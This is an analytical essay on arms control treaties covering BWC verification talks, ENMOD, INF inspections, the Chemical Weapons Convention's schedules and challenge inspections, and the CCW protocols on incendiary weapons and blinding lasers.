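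In September 2025, President Trump surprised the UN General Assembly by promising that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no document explained it.

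On 15 December 2025 the United States held an event in Geneva. *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), UNODA's flyer for the event, advertised it as covering AI and verification. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench reports that he raised verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it with AI.

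Fluegel thinks the technical doubts about the plan are well founded, but that other parties should treat it as a political opening because Washington has resisted verification for so long. The Trench is harsher, arguing that the president had no concrete system in mind. Events since then fit the second view better. When the working group met in August 2026, Iran had submitted the only working paper by the opening day, and on verification the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding". Software can compare declarations, trade data and publications far faster than a person can, but even better software would have no more access to a closed laboratory than its operators have.

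By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or informally, though they can reopen any of it until they adopt the whole report. They had settled almost all the wording on what future verification talks should cover, partly by borrowing from Article I. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that transfer controls remained among the hardest issues, because some states want easier access to materials and others want to keep the right to refuse exports. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

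The group's last five working days are 7–11 December 2026, and it reports to a review conference in 2027. Even if the group succeeds completely, the result would not include inspectors, because the draft would set up another working group to develop verification measures.

### ENMOD: a ban with a threshold

The environmental modification convention (ENMOD), which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1976, takes a different approach. It followed an American operation of 1967–72 in which aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the rainy season and turn enemy supply routes to mud. ENMOD forbids "military or any other hostile use" of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes, where the effects on another party are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators recorded what they meant by each word in an understanding attached to their report:

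| Word | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| widespread | covering an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres |
| long-lasting | lasting for months, or about a season |
| severe | involving serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets |

ENMOD covers effects that are "widespread, long-lasting or severe", so meeting one condition is enough. It forbids an artificial storm that floods 400 square kilometres, even if the water drains away in a week, and an artificial wave that hits a single harbour and kills thousands. It does not cover an artificial storm that soaks one valley for a few days and does little harm. These definitions apply only to ENMOD. Additional Protocol I of 1977 forbids means of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment, so all three conditions must hold, and its drafters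 understood "long-term" to mean decades.

Mexico objected during the negotiations that a threshold would seem to permit anything below it. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had drafted the text together, kept the threshold, and it spares the parties disputes over acts such as clearing fog from an airfield.

A state can violate the BWC in peacetime by stockpiling pathogens, but it can violate ENMOD only by carrying out an attack. ENMOD lets parties research weather weapons, build them and keep them ready. Whether an attack breaches the treaty depends on its area, duration and damage, which outsiders can measure, but they would still have to show that someone caused the event. The Pentagon could only estimate how much rain its cloud seeding had added to the monsoon, and a Laotian farmer would have had no way to tell the added rain from the rest.

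The definition of a "technique" also leaves out much environmental destruction. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, and the smoke spread over far more than several hundred square kilometres. Iraq had signed ENMOD but not ratified it, so it was not bound. Lawyers doubted that the treaty would have applied even if Iraq had ratified it, since burning a well damages the environment without turning a natural process into a weapon.

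ENMOD improves on the BWC in one respect, by letting a party that suspects a violation have a committee of experts establish the facts before anyone goes to the Security Council. The committee can only report its findings, and no party is known to have asked for one.

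## Treaties with inspectors: missiles and chemical weapons, 1987–2026

Neither the BWC nor ENMOD gives anyone the right to enter another state's laboratories or bases. For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union kept foreign inspectors away from its missiles on the grounds that inspection was a form of spying, so the superpowers' early arms treaties relied on satellites for verification. In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, introduced extensive data exchange and on-site inspection for the first time. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 then extended inspections to the civilian chemical industry.

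### Zero missiles

The INF Treaty forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to possess, produce or flight-test ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It covered ballistic and cruise missiles, whether conventional or nuclear. Missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal, and so did the nuclear warheads, which the owner could remove and keep before destroying a missile.

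Under a complete ban, one missile of the prohibited type is a violation wherever it is found. If the treaty had instead allowed each side 300 such missiles, a satellite photograph of one launcher in a forest would not prove a violation, because the launcher might belong to the permitted force. Inspectors would have to count the whole force quickly enough that nobody could move missiles from a site they had not yet visited to one they had. A complete ban also ends the lawful activity that could hide an unlawful missile, such as test flights, crew training and the supply of spare parts.

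The negotiators came close to limiting intermediate-range missiles instead of banning them. Under a formula discussed in 1986, each side would have kept 100 warheads on these missiles, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States. Gorbachev gave up the Soviet Union's 100 in July 1987, so inspectors would not have to tell permitted SS-20s, the main Soviet missiles in this class, from forbidden ones.

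A complete ban helps verification less when a lawful weapon closely resembles the banned one. The SS-25, a Soviet intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed, had a first stage much like that of the banned SS-20. The banned American ground-launched cruise missile was closely related to a lawful naval one. The parties therefore could not rely on satellites alone to verify compliance.

### Lists, visits and a factory gate

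The United States and the Soviet Union first listed how many missiles and launchers each had and where it kept them, in a memorandum reproduced with the treaty in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. In the summer of 1988 inspectors visited the listed sites and checked the lists against what they found. Other teams then watched the owners burn, crush, blow up or launch the missiles. By the deadline of June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

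After the first round, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then 10 a year for another five. A team flew to an agreed airport and, between four and 24 hours after landing, named the site it wanted to inspect. The host then had nine hours to get the team there. Inspections caused no diplomatic incident because the visiting side had a yearly quota to use and did not have to allege a violation.

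Inspectors had to be stationed permanently at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, because the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 missile there and went on assembling the SS-25, which looked similar and was still allowed. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gate around the clock. They measured any outgoing load large enough to hold a banned missile, X-rayed the canisters, and could have a few canisters opened each year. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that the Soviet Defence Ministry hired a group of young women with language degrees to work with the Americans at Votkinsk, and that some marriages followed.

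On request, Soviet crews also had to open the roofs of the shelters for their mobile intercontinental missiles, so that American satellites could see inside.

These arrangements worked well for the missiles on the lists but were weaker for anything else, because the short-notice teams could go only to listed sites. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had some SS-23s, a forbidden type that Moscow had supplied before the treaty. Inspectors had no right to look for them because East Germany was not a party.

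The inspections stopped on 1 June 2001, after 13 years, but the ban continued (The Jerusalem Post, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile beyond 500 kilometres. American intelligence officials later said they thought Russia had flown the missile a long way from a fixed test launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and a short way from a mobile launcher. In their account, the tests together produced a forbidden weapon. Russia said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire forbidden cruise missiles.

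Longer-lasting inspections might not have settled the dispute over the Russian missile, which did not come from Votkinsk and did not have to be tested at a listed site. But by then neither government had the right to inspect, and their experts were arguing over test data that the Americans would not publish in full. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Washington also objected that China, which was not a party, was free to build the missiles that the treaty banned. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

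### What counts as a chemical weapon

Chemical weapons are harder to recognise than missiles because most of the chemicals that can be used in war also have ordinary industrial uses. For this reason, the delegates in 1925 gave up on controlling their production. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has been in force since April 1997 and has 193 parties, nevertheless bans parties from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons under any circumstances, and requires them to destroy any they have. Parties may not attach reservations to these duties, so they cannot keep the right to retaliate that many states had kept under the Geneva Protocol.

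Article II defines a chemical weapon by the general purpose criterion, applying the same test of types and quantities as the BWC to toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them. The permitted purposes are:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work;
- protection against chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

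The definition also covers munitions and equipment designed specifically to spread these chemicals. Each element counts separately, so an empty gas shell and a drum of nerve agent are both chemical weapons.

Under this test, a waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but a cylinder of the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if a soldier loads it into a helicopter to drop on a town.

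The convention also settles an old dispute over tear gas by letting police use riot control agents but banning their use as a method of warfare. The text printed in Latvia's official gazette, Latvijas Vēstnesis, defines these agents as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects "disappear within a short time" after exposure ends. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague, noted in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) that states have no duty to accept regular inspections of their riot control agents. His staff therefore cannot confirm that the agents are kept for police use.

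### What the schedules are for

Because no inspectorate could visit every factory that handles toxic chemicals, the CWC lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must report and where inspectors go. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) gives the criteria. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 holds chemicals that have some legitimate uses but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 holds chemicals, such as phosgene, that could be used in weapons but that industry also produces on a large scale.

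The draft that the Conference on Disarmament negotiated in Geneva kept the definition in Article II and put the schedules in an annex. The final annex adds that "these Schedules do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so an unlisted chemical can still be a weapon.

In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. It is not listed in any schedule. Laboratories searching for painkillers have synthesized it since the 1990s, but abandoned it as too dangerous. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the director-general said he had replied that any toxic chemical used for its toxicity to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whether it is natural or synthetic.

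In 2019, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok family of nerve agents to Schedule 1. The agents were already illegal as weapons, but the listing required states to declare any permitted production of them and accept inspectors.

This arrangement answers the Western objection to thresholds in the BWC talks, because under the CWC an amount below the threshold is exempt only from the reporting rules, and the purpose test still applies. But a violation below the threshold is unlikely to be found, because nobody has to report it, so the thresholds matter a good deal in practice.

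| Chemicals | Example | Plant declared above, per year | Routine inspection above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin | nearly all permitted production | any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, part B | thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | methanol | 200 tonnes (30 for some containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes |

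Part A of Schedule 2 contains more dangerous substances and has lower limits. For the most sensitive of them, a plant that handles more than one kilogram must be declared, and one that handles more than ten kilograms is open to inspection. The inspection limit is usually ten times the declaration limit, according to *Thresholds*, published by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). This gap keeps inspectors from spending time on the smallest producers.

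### One plant at three sizes

Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in inks and dyes, is one chemical step away from mustard gas. It is listed in part B of Schedule 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The rules for it are in Part VII of the convention's Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reprints. A hypothetical plant that makes thiodiglycol for an ink company can illustrate how these rules work.

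At 0.5 tonnes a year, the plant is below both limits, so its government does not have to declare it and inspectors will not make routine visits. The ban still applies in full. If the owner intends to use the half-tonne for mustard gas, the chemical already counts as a weapon, but outsiders would have to learn of the plan from intelligence, a whistle-blower or a customs officer. An army would want far more than half a tonne for a campaign, but a terrorist group would not.

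At 5 tonnes, the state must declare the plant but does not have to accept routine inspections of it. The declaration gives the site's name, owner and address, down to the building, along with the plant's capacity and how much thiodiglycol it made, processed, used, imported and exported. It also states the purpose, such as sale to a domestic ink manufacturer. The government reports on the past year within 90 days of its end, and on the coming year at least 60 days before it starts. If the owner later plans to make more, the state must report the extra production at least five days before it begins.

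These reports are routine for a state with an established chemical industry. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* records that Britain submitted its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025, about two weeks before the deadline.

At 50 tonnes, the plant must be declared and is also open to routine inspection. The first visit should take place within a year of the first declaration. Inspectors then assess the site's risk based on how toxic its products are, how much it stores and how easily someone could convert it to make weapons. That assessment guides how often they return, up to two routine inspections a year.

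Both limits cover production in the previous three calendar years and expected production in the next one, so an owner cannot escape them by cutting production for a few months. A plant that made 50 tonnes in 2024 and half a tonne in each later year is still open to inspection in 2027.

### Four days in a factory

The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection, and the inspection lasts at most 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors check that the site is not making any Schedule 1 chemical, that its output matches the declaration, and that nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol to a forbidden use.

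Much of the inspection consists of checking records. Suppose the plant declared 50 tonnes, and its records show 43 tonnes sold to ink makers, six in the storage tank and one sent for disposal as substandard. Inspectors can compare these figures with invoices, the level in the tank and purchases of raw materials. If the plant bought enough raw material for 60 tonnes, the managers have to explain the difference. Inspectors also follow the pipes from the delivery area to the reactor and on to storage, examine the waste equipment, and take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

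The American Chemical Society describes these routine visits as cooperative events to check what is in the declarations. They are a good way to keep law-abiding firms compliant and to prevent cheating at large, declared plants. They offer much less protection against a small plant that a government has chosen not to declare.

Companies worried that foreign inspectors would learn their trade secrets, so the convention provides for managed access, a set of rules for protecting secrets during a visit. Routine Schedule 2 inspections focus on the declared plant, and managed access can govern requests to see the rest of the site. A manager may take confidential papers out of an office, cover a control panel or log off a computer. The host may restrict an analysis to whether a scheduled chemical or one of its breakdown products is present, so that the results do not reveal the formula of a new dye,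 for example. In a large complex, inspectors may enter a random selection of buildings instead of all of them.

Each of these measures could also hide a violation, so in a challenge inspection a state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. For example, if it refuses to let inspectors see an object behind a sheet, it might let one of them feel the object's shape or take a wipe sample from the floor beside it. The inspectors report how much access they received, so there is a record of any obstruction.

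### The stocks and the inspectors

Eight states declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of agent. According to NACWC, the plant at Blue Grass, Kentucky, destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. The convention set a deadline of 2007, extendable to 2012. Russia and the United States missed it, mostly because burning or neutralising old nerve agent near people's homes was slow and expensive. The other parties let them finish under closer reporting.

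Fourteen states had also declared 97 factories for making chemical weapons. By August 2025, according to the OPCW, they had destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work. OPCW staff had by then carried out 3,518 inspections of weapons, storage sites and destruction plants, and 4,891 of industry in more than 80 countries. These figures cover only what states declared, and Syria left out a large part of its programme. Japanese forces abandoned chemical munitions in China during the Second World War, and about 25,000 of the declared items still awaited destruction in January 2026.

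In 2025 the OPCW made 200 industry inspections, 130 of them at plants making unlisted organic chemicals. These plants warrant inspection because many can switch from one product to another within weeks, and a plant that makes pesticides has much of the equipment it would need to make nerve agents.

The inspectorate planned 210 industry visits for 2026. In March its director-general warned that travel costs and insecurity might make this impossible, and unpaid contributions then became the larger problem. The Russian state agency TASS reported in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) that members had failed to pay about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told all divisions to pause operational work from December 1. A state can therefore reduce inspections by paying late, without leaving the convention.

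### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine inspections under the CWC cover declared sites. A party that suspects another of violating the convention can also demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any place on the other's territory or under its control, declared or not, including a military base. *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, describes this as the most significant aspect of the convention.

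The requesting state sends its request, with the location and its reasons, to the director-general and to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all Council members (31) vote to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. Under the BWC, by contrast, an inquiry needs the Security Council's approval.

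The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It cannot refuse the inspection, but it can argue about where the site's boundary runs and how much the team may see. Within 12 hours of the landing it must start recording the vehicles that leave, and the inspectors later take over monitoring the exits. The team must get inside the boundary within 108 hours of landing and then has up to 84 hours to work. A violating state can therefore have as much as five days between the first warning and the inspectors' entry, which is long enough to move drums and shred documents but perhaps not to clean a production line, because traces of nerve agents and their breakdown products can persist in concrete, seals and soil for years.

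According to the OPCW, no party had requested such an inspection by October 2025. The director-general's detailed account of his staff's work in March 2026 did not mention one. The organisation has only rehearsed the procedure in exercises.

One explanation is that the threat of inspection deters violations. A government considering a secret plant knows that any neighbour could have inspectors sent there within days, so it decides not to build. If deterrence works, there is nothing to inspect and no evidence that it worked. The routine system may also have removed much of the need for such inspections. A state with a question can first ask for clarification, which the other state must provide within ten days, and this resolves many doubts.

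Governments have suspected violations and still not requested a challenge inspection, which counts against this explanation. In the convention's early years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. Iran denied the accusations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in 2018 before they bombed Syrian sites. That inspection might not have added much, because OPCW investigators were already travelling to Syria under a different mandate. Syria is nonetheless the hardest case for the deterrence view, because it joined the convention in 2013 and kept part of its programme secret for years, although any party could have demanded to see the sites.

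A government that suspects a violation has reasons not to request an inspection. It may have to reveal what its spies know to identify the right building. If the inspectors find nothing, because the intelligence was wrong or the chemicals are gone, the accused government can cite the report as proof of innocence. It can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's sensitive bases. No government has ever made such a request, so the first would be an international event in itself, which makes each government more inclined to leave it to another.

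On balance, the disuse of challenge inspections looks more like a failure than a success, though the parties' timidity seems more to blame than the procedure. The Executive Council has never blocked an inspection, and the 31 votes needed to do so would be hard to find. The INF Treaty avoided the problem by giving each side a yearly allowance of inspections that required no accusation. That was easier with two parties, a closed list of sites and an equal interest in inspecting. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties, most of which cannot monitor the others, so an allowance would probably have gone to a few large states. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* (October 2026), Britain called on the parties to strengthen and update verification through their 2028 review conference but did not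 propose any change to challenge inspections.

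## Blinding lasers and other weapons defined by design, 1980–1995

CCW Protocol III (1980), on incendiary weapons, and Protocol IV (1995), on blinding lasers, define a weapon by what its makers designed it to do. By contrast, a chemical's legality under the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on what its holder wants it for, and a weapon's legality under CCW Protocol I depends on what its fragments do in the body.

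### Fire and smoke

Protocol III, which followed the heavy use of napalm in Vietnam, mainly restricts the use of incendiary weapons near civilians and does not ban the weapons themselves. A party may not drop them from aircraft on a military target inside a concentration of civilians. It may fire them from the ground at such a target if the target is clearly separate from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Incendiary Weapons* calls this distinction arbitrary because air-dropped and ground-launched weapons cause equally severe burns.

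These rules apply only to weapons that fit the definition. The text reprinted by the University of Minnesota's Human Rights Library defines an incendiary weapon as one "primarily designed to set fire to objects or to cause burn injury to persons". It excludes munitions with "incidental incendiary effects", such as smoke, tracer and signalling munitions.

White phosphorus catches fire in air and gives off thick white smoke, so armies put it in shells to hide troops or mark targets. It also burns deep into flesh. Burns on only a tenth of the body are often fatal, according to the campaign group Human Rights Watch. The group lists reports of white phosphorus use by Russia in Chechnya, the United States and Britain in Iraq, Israel in Lebanon and Gaza, Ethiopia in Somalia, and both NATO and the Taliban in Afghanistan, all between 1994 and 2009.

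Protocol III defines an incendiary weapon by the purpose it was designed for, so a white phosphorus shell designed to make smoke falls outside the protocol even when a gunner fires it to burn people. At Fallujah in Iraq in 2004, American artillery used such shells to drive fighters out of their trenches and then killed them with high explosive.

Human Rights Watch (2011) wants the parties to define incendiary weapons by their effects rather than their design. Norwegian People's Aid's *Incendiary Weapons* calls for a ban on all of them, including white phosphorus, arguing that armies can make smoke screens by other means.

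One argument for the present wording is that the text mentions smoke by name, so the states that joined accepted a treaty that exempted smoke shells. Smoke also protects soldiers who have to cross open ground. A test based on effects would be hard to draft. If it covered only weapons whose primary effect is burning, as Protocol I does for fragments, it would still exempt a shell that mostly makes smoke, but extending it to any weapon that burns people would bring in flares and tracer bullets.

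The defenders interpret the protocol correctly, but the critics have the better argument about what it should cover, at least for shells fired to burn people, because the need for smoke does not justify that use. The CCW's consensus rule has kept the parties from even discussing a change. In 2022 Ireland proposed a review of Protocol III, and two states blocked it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the CCW's review conference in November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), disputes over procedure then kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention.

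### Lasers and the eye

Armies began using lasers in the mid-1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later used them to guide bombs and missiles. Many of these lasers are dangerous to look at. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light (wavelengths of about 400 to 1,400 nanometres) on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, so even a low-energy beam can burn the retina in a fraction of a second. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more of the beam.

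The United States began to develop lasers as weapons in the mid-1970s. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) cites estimates that the country had spent more than $400 million on them by 1995 without fully fielding any system. Peters was a consultant to Human Rights Watch, which campaigned against these weapons. The most advanced of the US systems was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and jam enemy optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away.

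Britain put a dazzling laser on some of its warships in the early 1980s. In the autumn of 1989, American aircrews reported four incidents in which Soviet ships had shone lasers at them, including one that injured a crew member's sight. In the spring of 1995, the Chinese company Norinco offered a tripod-mounted "laser disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair. Norinco promised in its sales leaflet that the weapon would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers.

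At an international Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland tried to have the use of lasers against people declared illegal. They failed, partly because most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, which Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer, describes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. At the first, the experts considered whether anyone was likely to make these weapons in quantity. At the second they studied the technology and the medical effects, and at the third they compared blindness with other war injuries. At the fourth, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed the law. They disagreed about whether the rule against unnecessary suffering already covered blinding, but most wanted a new CCW protocol.

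The ICRC held the third meeting because opponents of a ban said it was better to be blinded than killed. American army lawyers had made a similar argument in 1988, when they concluded that a laser injury was more humane than the injuries other weapons cause. The experts' figures weaken this argument. Rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within 50 days, while soldiers with burned retinas never do. An army that swapped rifles for lasers would save some lives but blind many people who would otherwise have recovered. An army probably wouldn't make such a swap anyway, since it could use lasers to blind soldiers and then shoot them.

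By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol, and only the United States openly opposed it at the preparatory talks. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes. The Pentagon began a high-level study, and in July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry in favour of a ban. On 1 September, Perry prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and backed negotiations. He had found little support for blinding among senior officers. One of his officials, Jan Lodal, told the *Washington Post* that many people were uncomfortable with blinding and that it met "no ascertainable military requirements".

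The day before Perry's announcement, the army had signed a $16.8 million contract for the first of about 2,500 LCMS units it planned to buy. On 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the protocol, the Pentagon cancelled the programme.

### The text, clause by clause

The Vienna conference met mainly to revise the CCW's rules on landmines, and the chairman set aside four half-days for lasers. The conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995.

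Article 1 forbids parties to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether blinding is their "sole combat function" or just "one of their combat functions". The phrase "specifically designed" comes from Perry's announcement. In Vienna, the American delegates said "specifically" would cover a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions, but the French took it to mean "exclusively". Under the French reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving the weapon a second use. The word "sole" had created the same weakness in the 1899 gas declaration. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American meaning into the text.

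The ban in Article 1 protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. It does not protect a soldier looking through binoculars or a telescopic sight. The United States wanted this limit so that it could keep lasers for use against optical equipment.

Article 1 also forbids parties to transfer such weapons to anyone, whether a state or an armed group. Austria proposed this clause because a party could otherwise sell the weapons to a country outside the treaty that was free to use them. Several delegations thought the clause would complicate the talks but agreed to consult their governments, and it was added at the last session. Peters describes Protocol IV as the first treaty to ban both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon.

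Article 2 covers all other military lasers. The parties must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people with them, including by training their troops. This was the hardest clause to agree. The ICRC and most states would have accepted a plain ban on blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face a war crimes charge. Germany answered that governments should worry about the victims of blinding before possible defendants. It suggested a ban on ordering troops to blind people, but China pointed out that this would not cover a soldier who did it on his own initiative. The final wording places the duty on states, which must take precautions but need not guarantee that no one is blinded.

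Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military uses of lasers. A small group of delegations added the words "including laser systems used against optical equipment" late in the negotiations.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as a loss of vision that is irreversible, uncorrectable and "seriously disabling". It sets the threshold at visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen scale. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 200 feet. The United States had proposed a stricter threshold of 20/400, which would have covered fewer injuries.

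John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, told delegates that visual acuity was the wrong measure. Acuity tests measure how blurred a person's sight is, and the usual definitions of blindness come from work on diseases such as cataracts. But a laser destroys patches of the retina and leaves holes in the field of view. Marshall recommended describing the disability in words. Some delegations insisted on a number to judge whether someone had broken the protocol, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The conference adopted both.

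The test also measures both eyes together, so a soldier who loses all sight in one eye does not count as blind if the other still works. A laser injury in Colorado would almost certainly fall short of the protocol's threshold too, because it affected only one eye. In 2017 someone on the ground shone a green laser into a helicopter cockpit and burned the retina of Justin Misuraca, a respiratory therapist in the crew. Weiser reports in *Laser forces Colo. State Patrol crew to abort landing* that Misuraca permanently lost 30 per cent of his vision, in the shape of an upside-down V.

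### What the protocol leaves out

Protocol IV does not forbid parties to develop, produce or keep blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production. Four spoke against this, arguing that a production ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate one. The chairman agreed that a production ban would require intrusive inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had banned production without inspections, so verification was not strictly necessary, but delegates had little reason to copy that treaty, given its record.

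The protocol has no inspectors and no procedure for complaints. Austria, with strong support from India, had proposed requiring the parties to consult each other about problems. According to Doswald-Beck, the proposal failed more from lack of time than from opposition. The conference recorded its view that states still needed to achieve a "total prohibition" of blinding lasers, but states have never added one.

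Less than three weeks after the conference, an American army lawyer argued in a memorandum that the parties had meant to prohibit only mass blinding, and that blinding an individual enemy soldier was therefore still legal. Nothing in the protocol's text supports this reading. Perry rejected it in May 1996, after two members of Congress complained. He accepted that the protocol allowed research and production but said that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use.

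### Four lasers

A tank's rangefinder sends out a pulse of light and times its return. Many rangefinders work at 1,064 nanometres, a wavelength that reaches the retina. Article 1 does not apply to them because they are designed to measure distance, and Article 3 exempts accidental injuries from the ban. The state must still train its crews, and it can also buy rangefinders that are safe for the eyes. A gunner who deliberately points the rangefinder at an infantryman's face does not breach Article 1, because the device's design has not changed. His state would breach Article 2 if it had ordered this or had not tried to prevent it.

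A dazzler overwhelms a person's sight for a few seconds or minutes, for instance to stop a driver approaching a checkpoint. It is lawful because its makers designed it to have a temporary effect. However, Doswald-Beck notes that any laser strong enough to blind someone temporarily at one range will blind them permanently at a closer one. A state could therefore build a very powerful laser, call it a dazzler and specify a minimum safe distance that soldiers are unlikely to keep to in combat. An outsider would need the design documents to show that permanent blinding was one of its functions.

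Some lasers attack sensors. A beam aimed at a camera that feeds a screen inside a tank ruins the camera but leaves the crew's eyes unharmed, while a beam aimed at binoculars passes through the glass without harming it and burns the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck and Peters both argue that this injury is direct, so a state cannot excuse it as "incidental" under Article 3. That is a fair reading of Article 3, but Article 1 covers only unenhanced vision, so it may not ban blinding someone through binoculars in the first place. A lawyer would then have to rely on the general rule against unnecessary suffering, and the delegates had wanted a specific protocol because governments disagreed about that rule.

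The LCMS falls between a laser for use against sensors and one for use against eyes. The Pentagon maintained that it was meant for optics and not for blinding people, but it could blind the naked eye at long range, and an army legal review had not ruled out using it that way. Whether Article 1 covered it would have depended on whether the designers had included blinding among its functions. The system was cancelled before that question was answered.

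The ZM-87 is the clearest example of a weapon meant to injure eyes. Its leaflet listed this as "one of its major applications", alongside damaging sensors. The protocol's phrase "one of their combat functions" covers a weapon with two uses, so the seller could only reply that it meant temporary injuries. If the makers intended permanent injuries, a party would violate the protocol by firing a ZM-87 at soldiers or selling it abroad, but not by building and stockpiling the weapon.

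### The record since 1995

Protocol IV entered into force on 30 July 1998 and has about 110 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Members of the International Criminal Court have made using blinding laser weapons a war crime for states that accept the amendment.

No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale, but governments still accuse each other of pointing lasers at crews. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors with a laser, and in 2025 Germany said that a Chinese warship had aimed a laser at a German aircraft over the Red Sea. China rejected these accusations. Even if true, they do not show a violation, because the reported injuries were minor or temporary and nobody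 has established what the lasers were designed to do.

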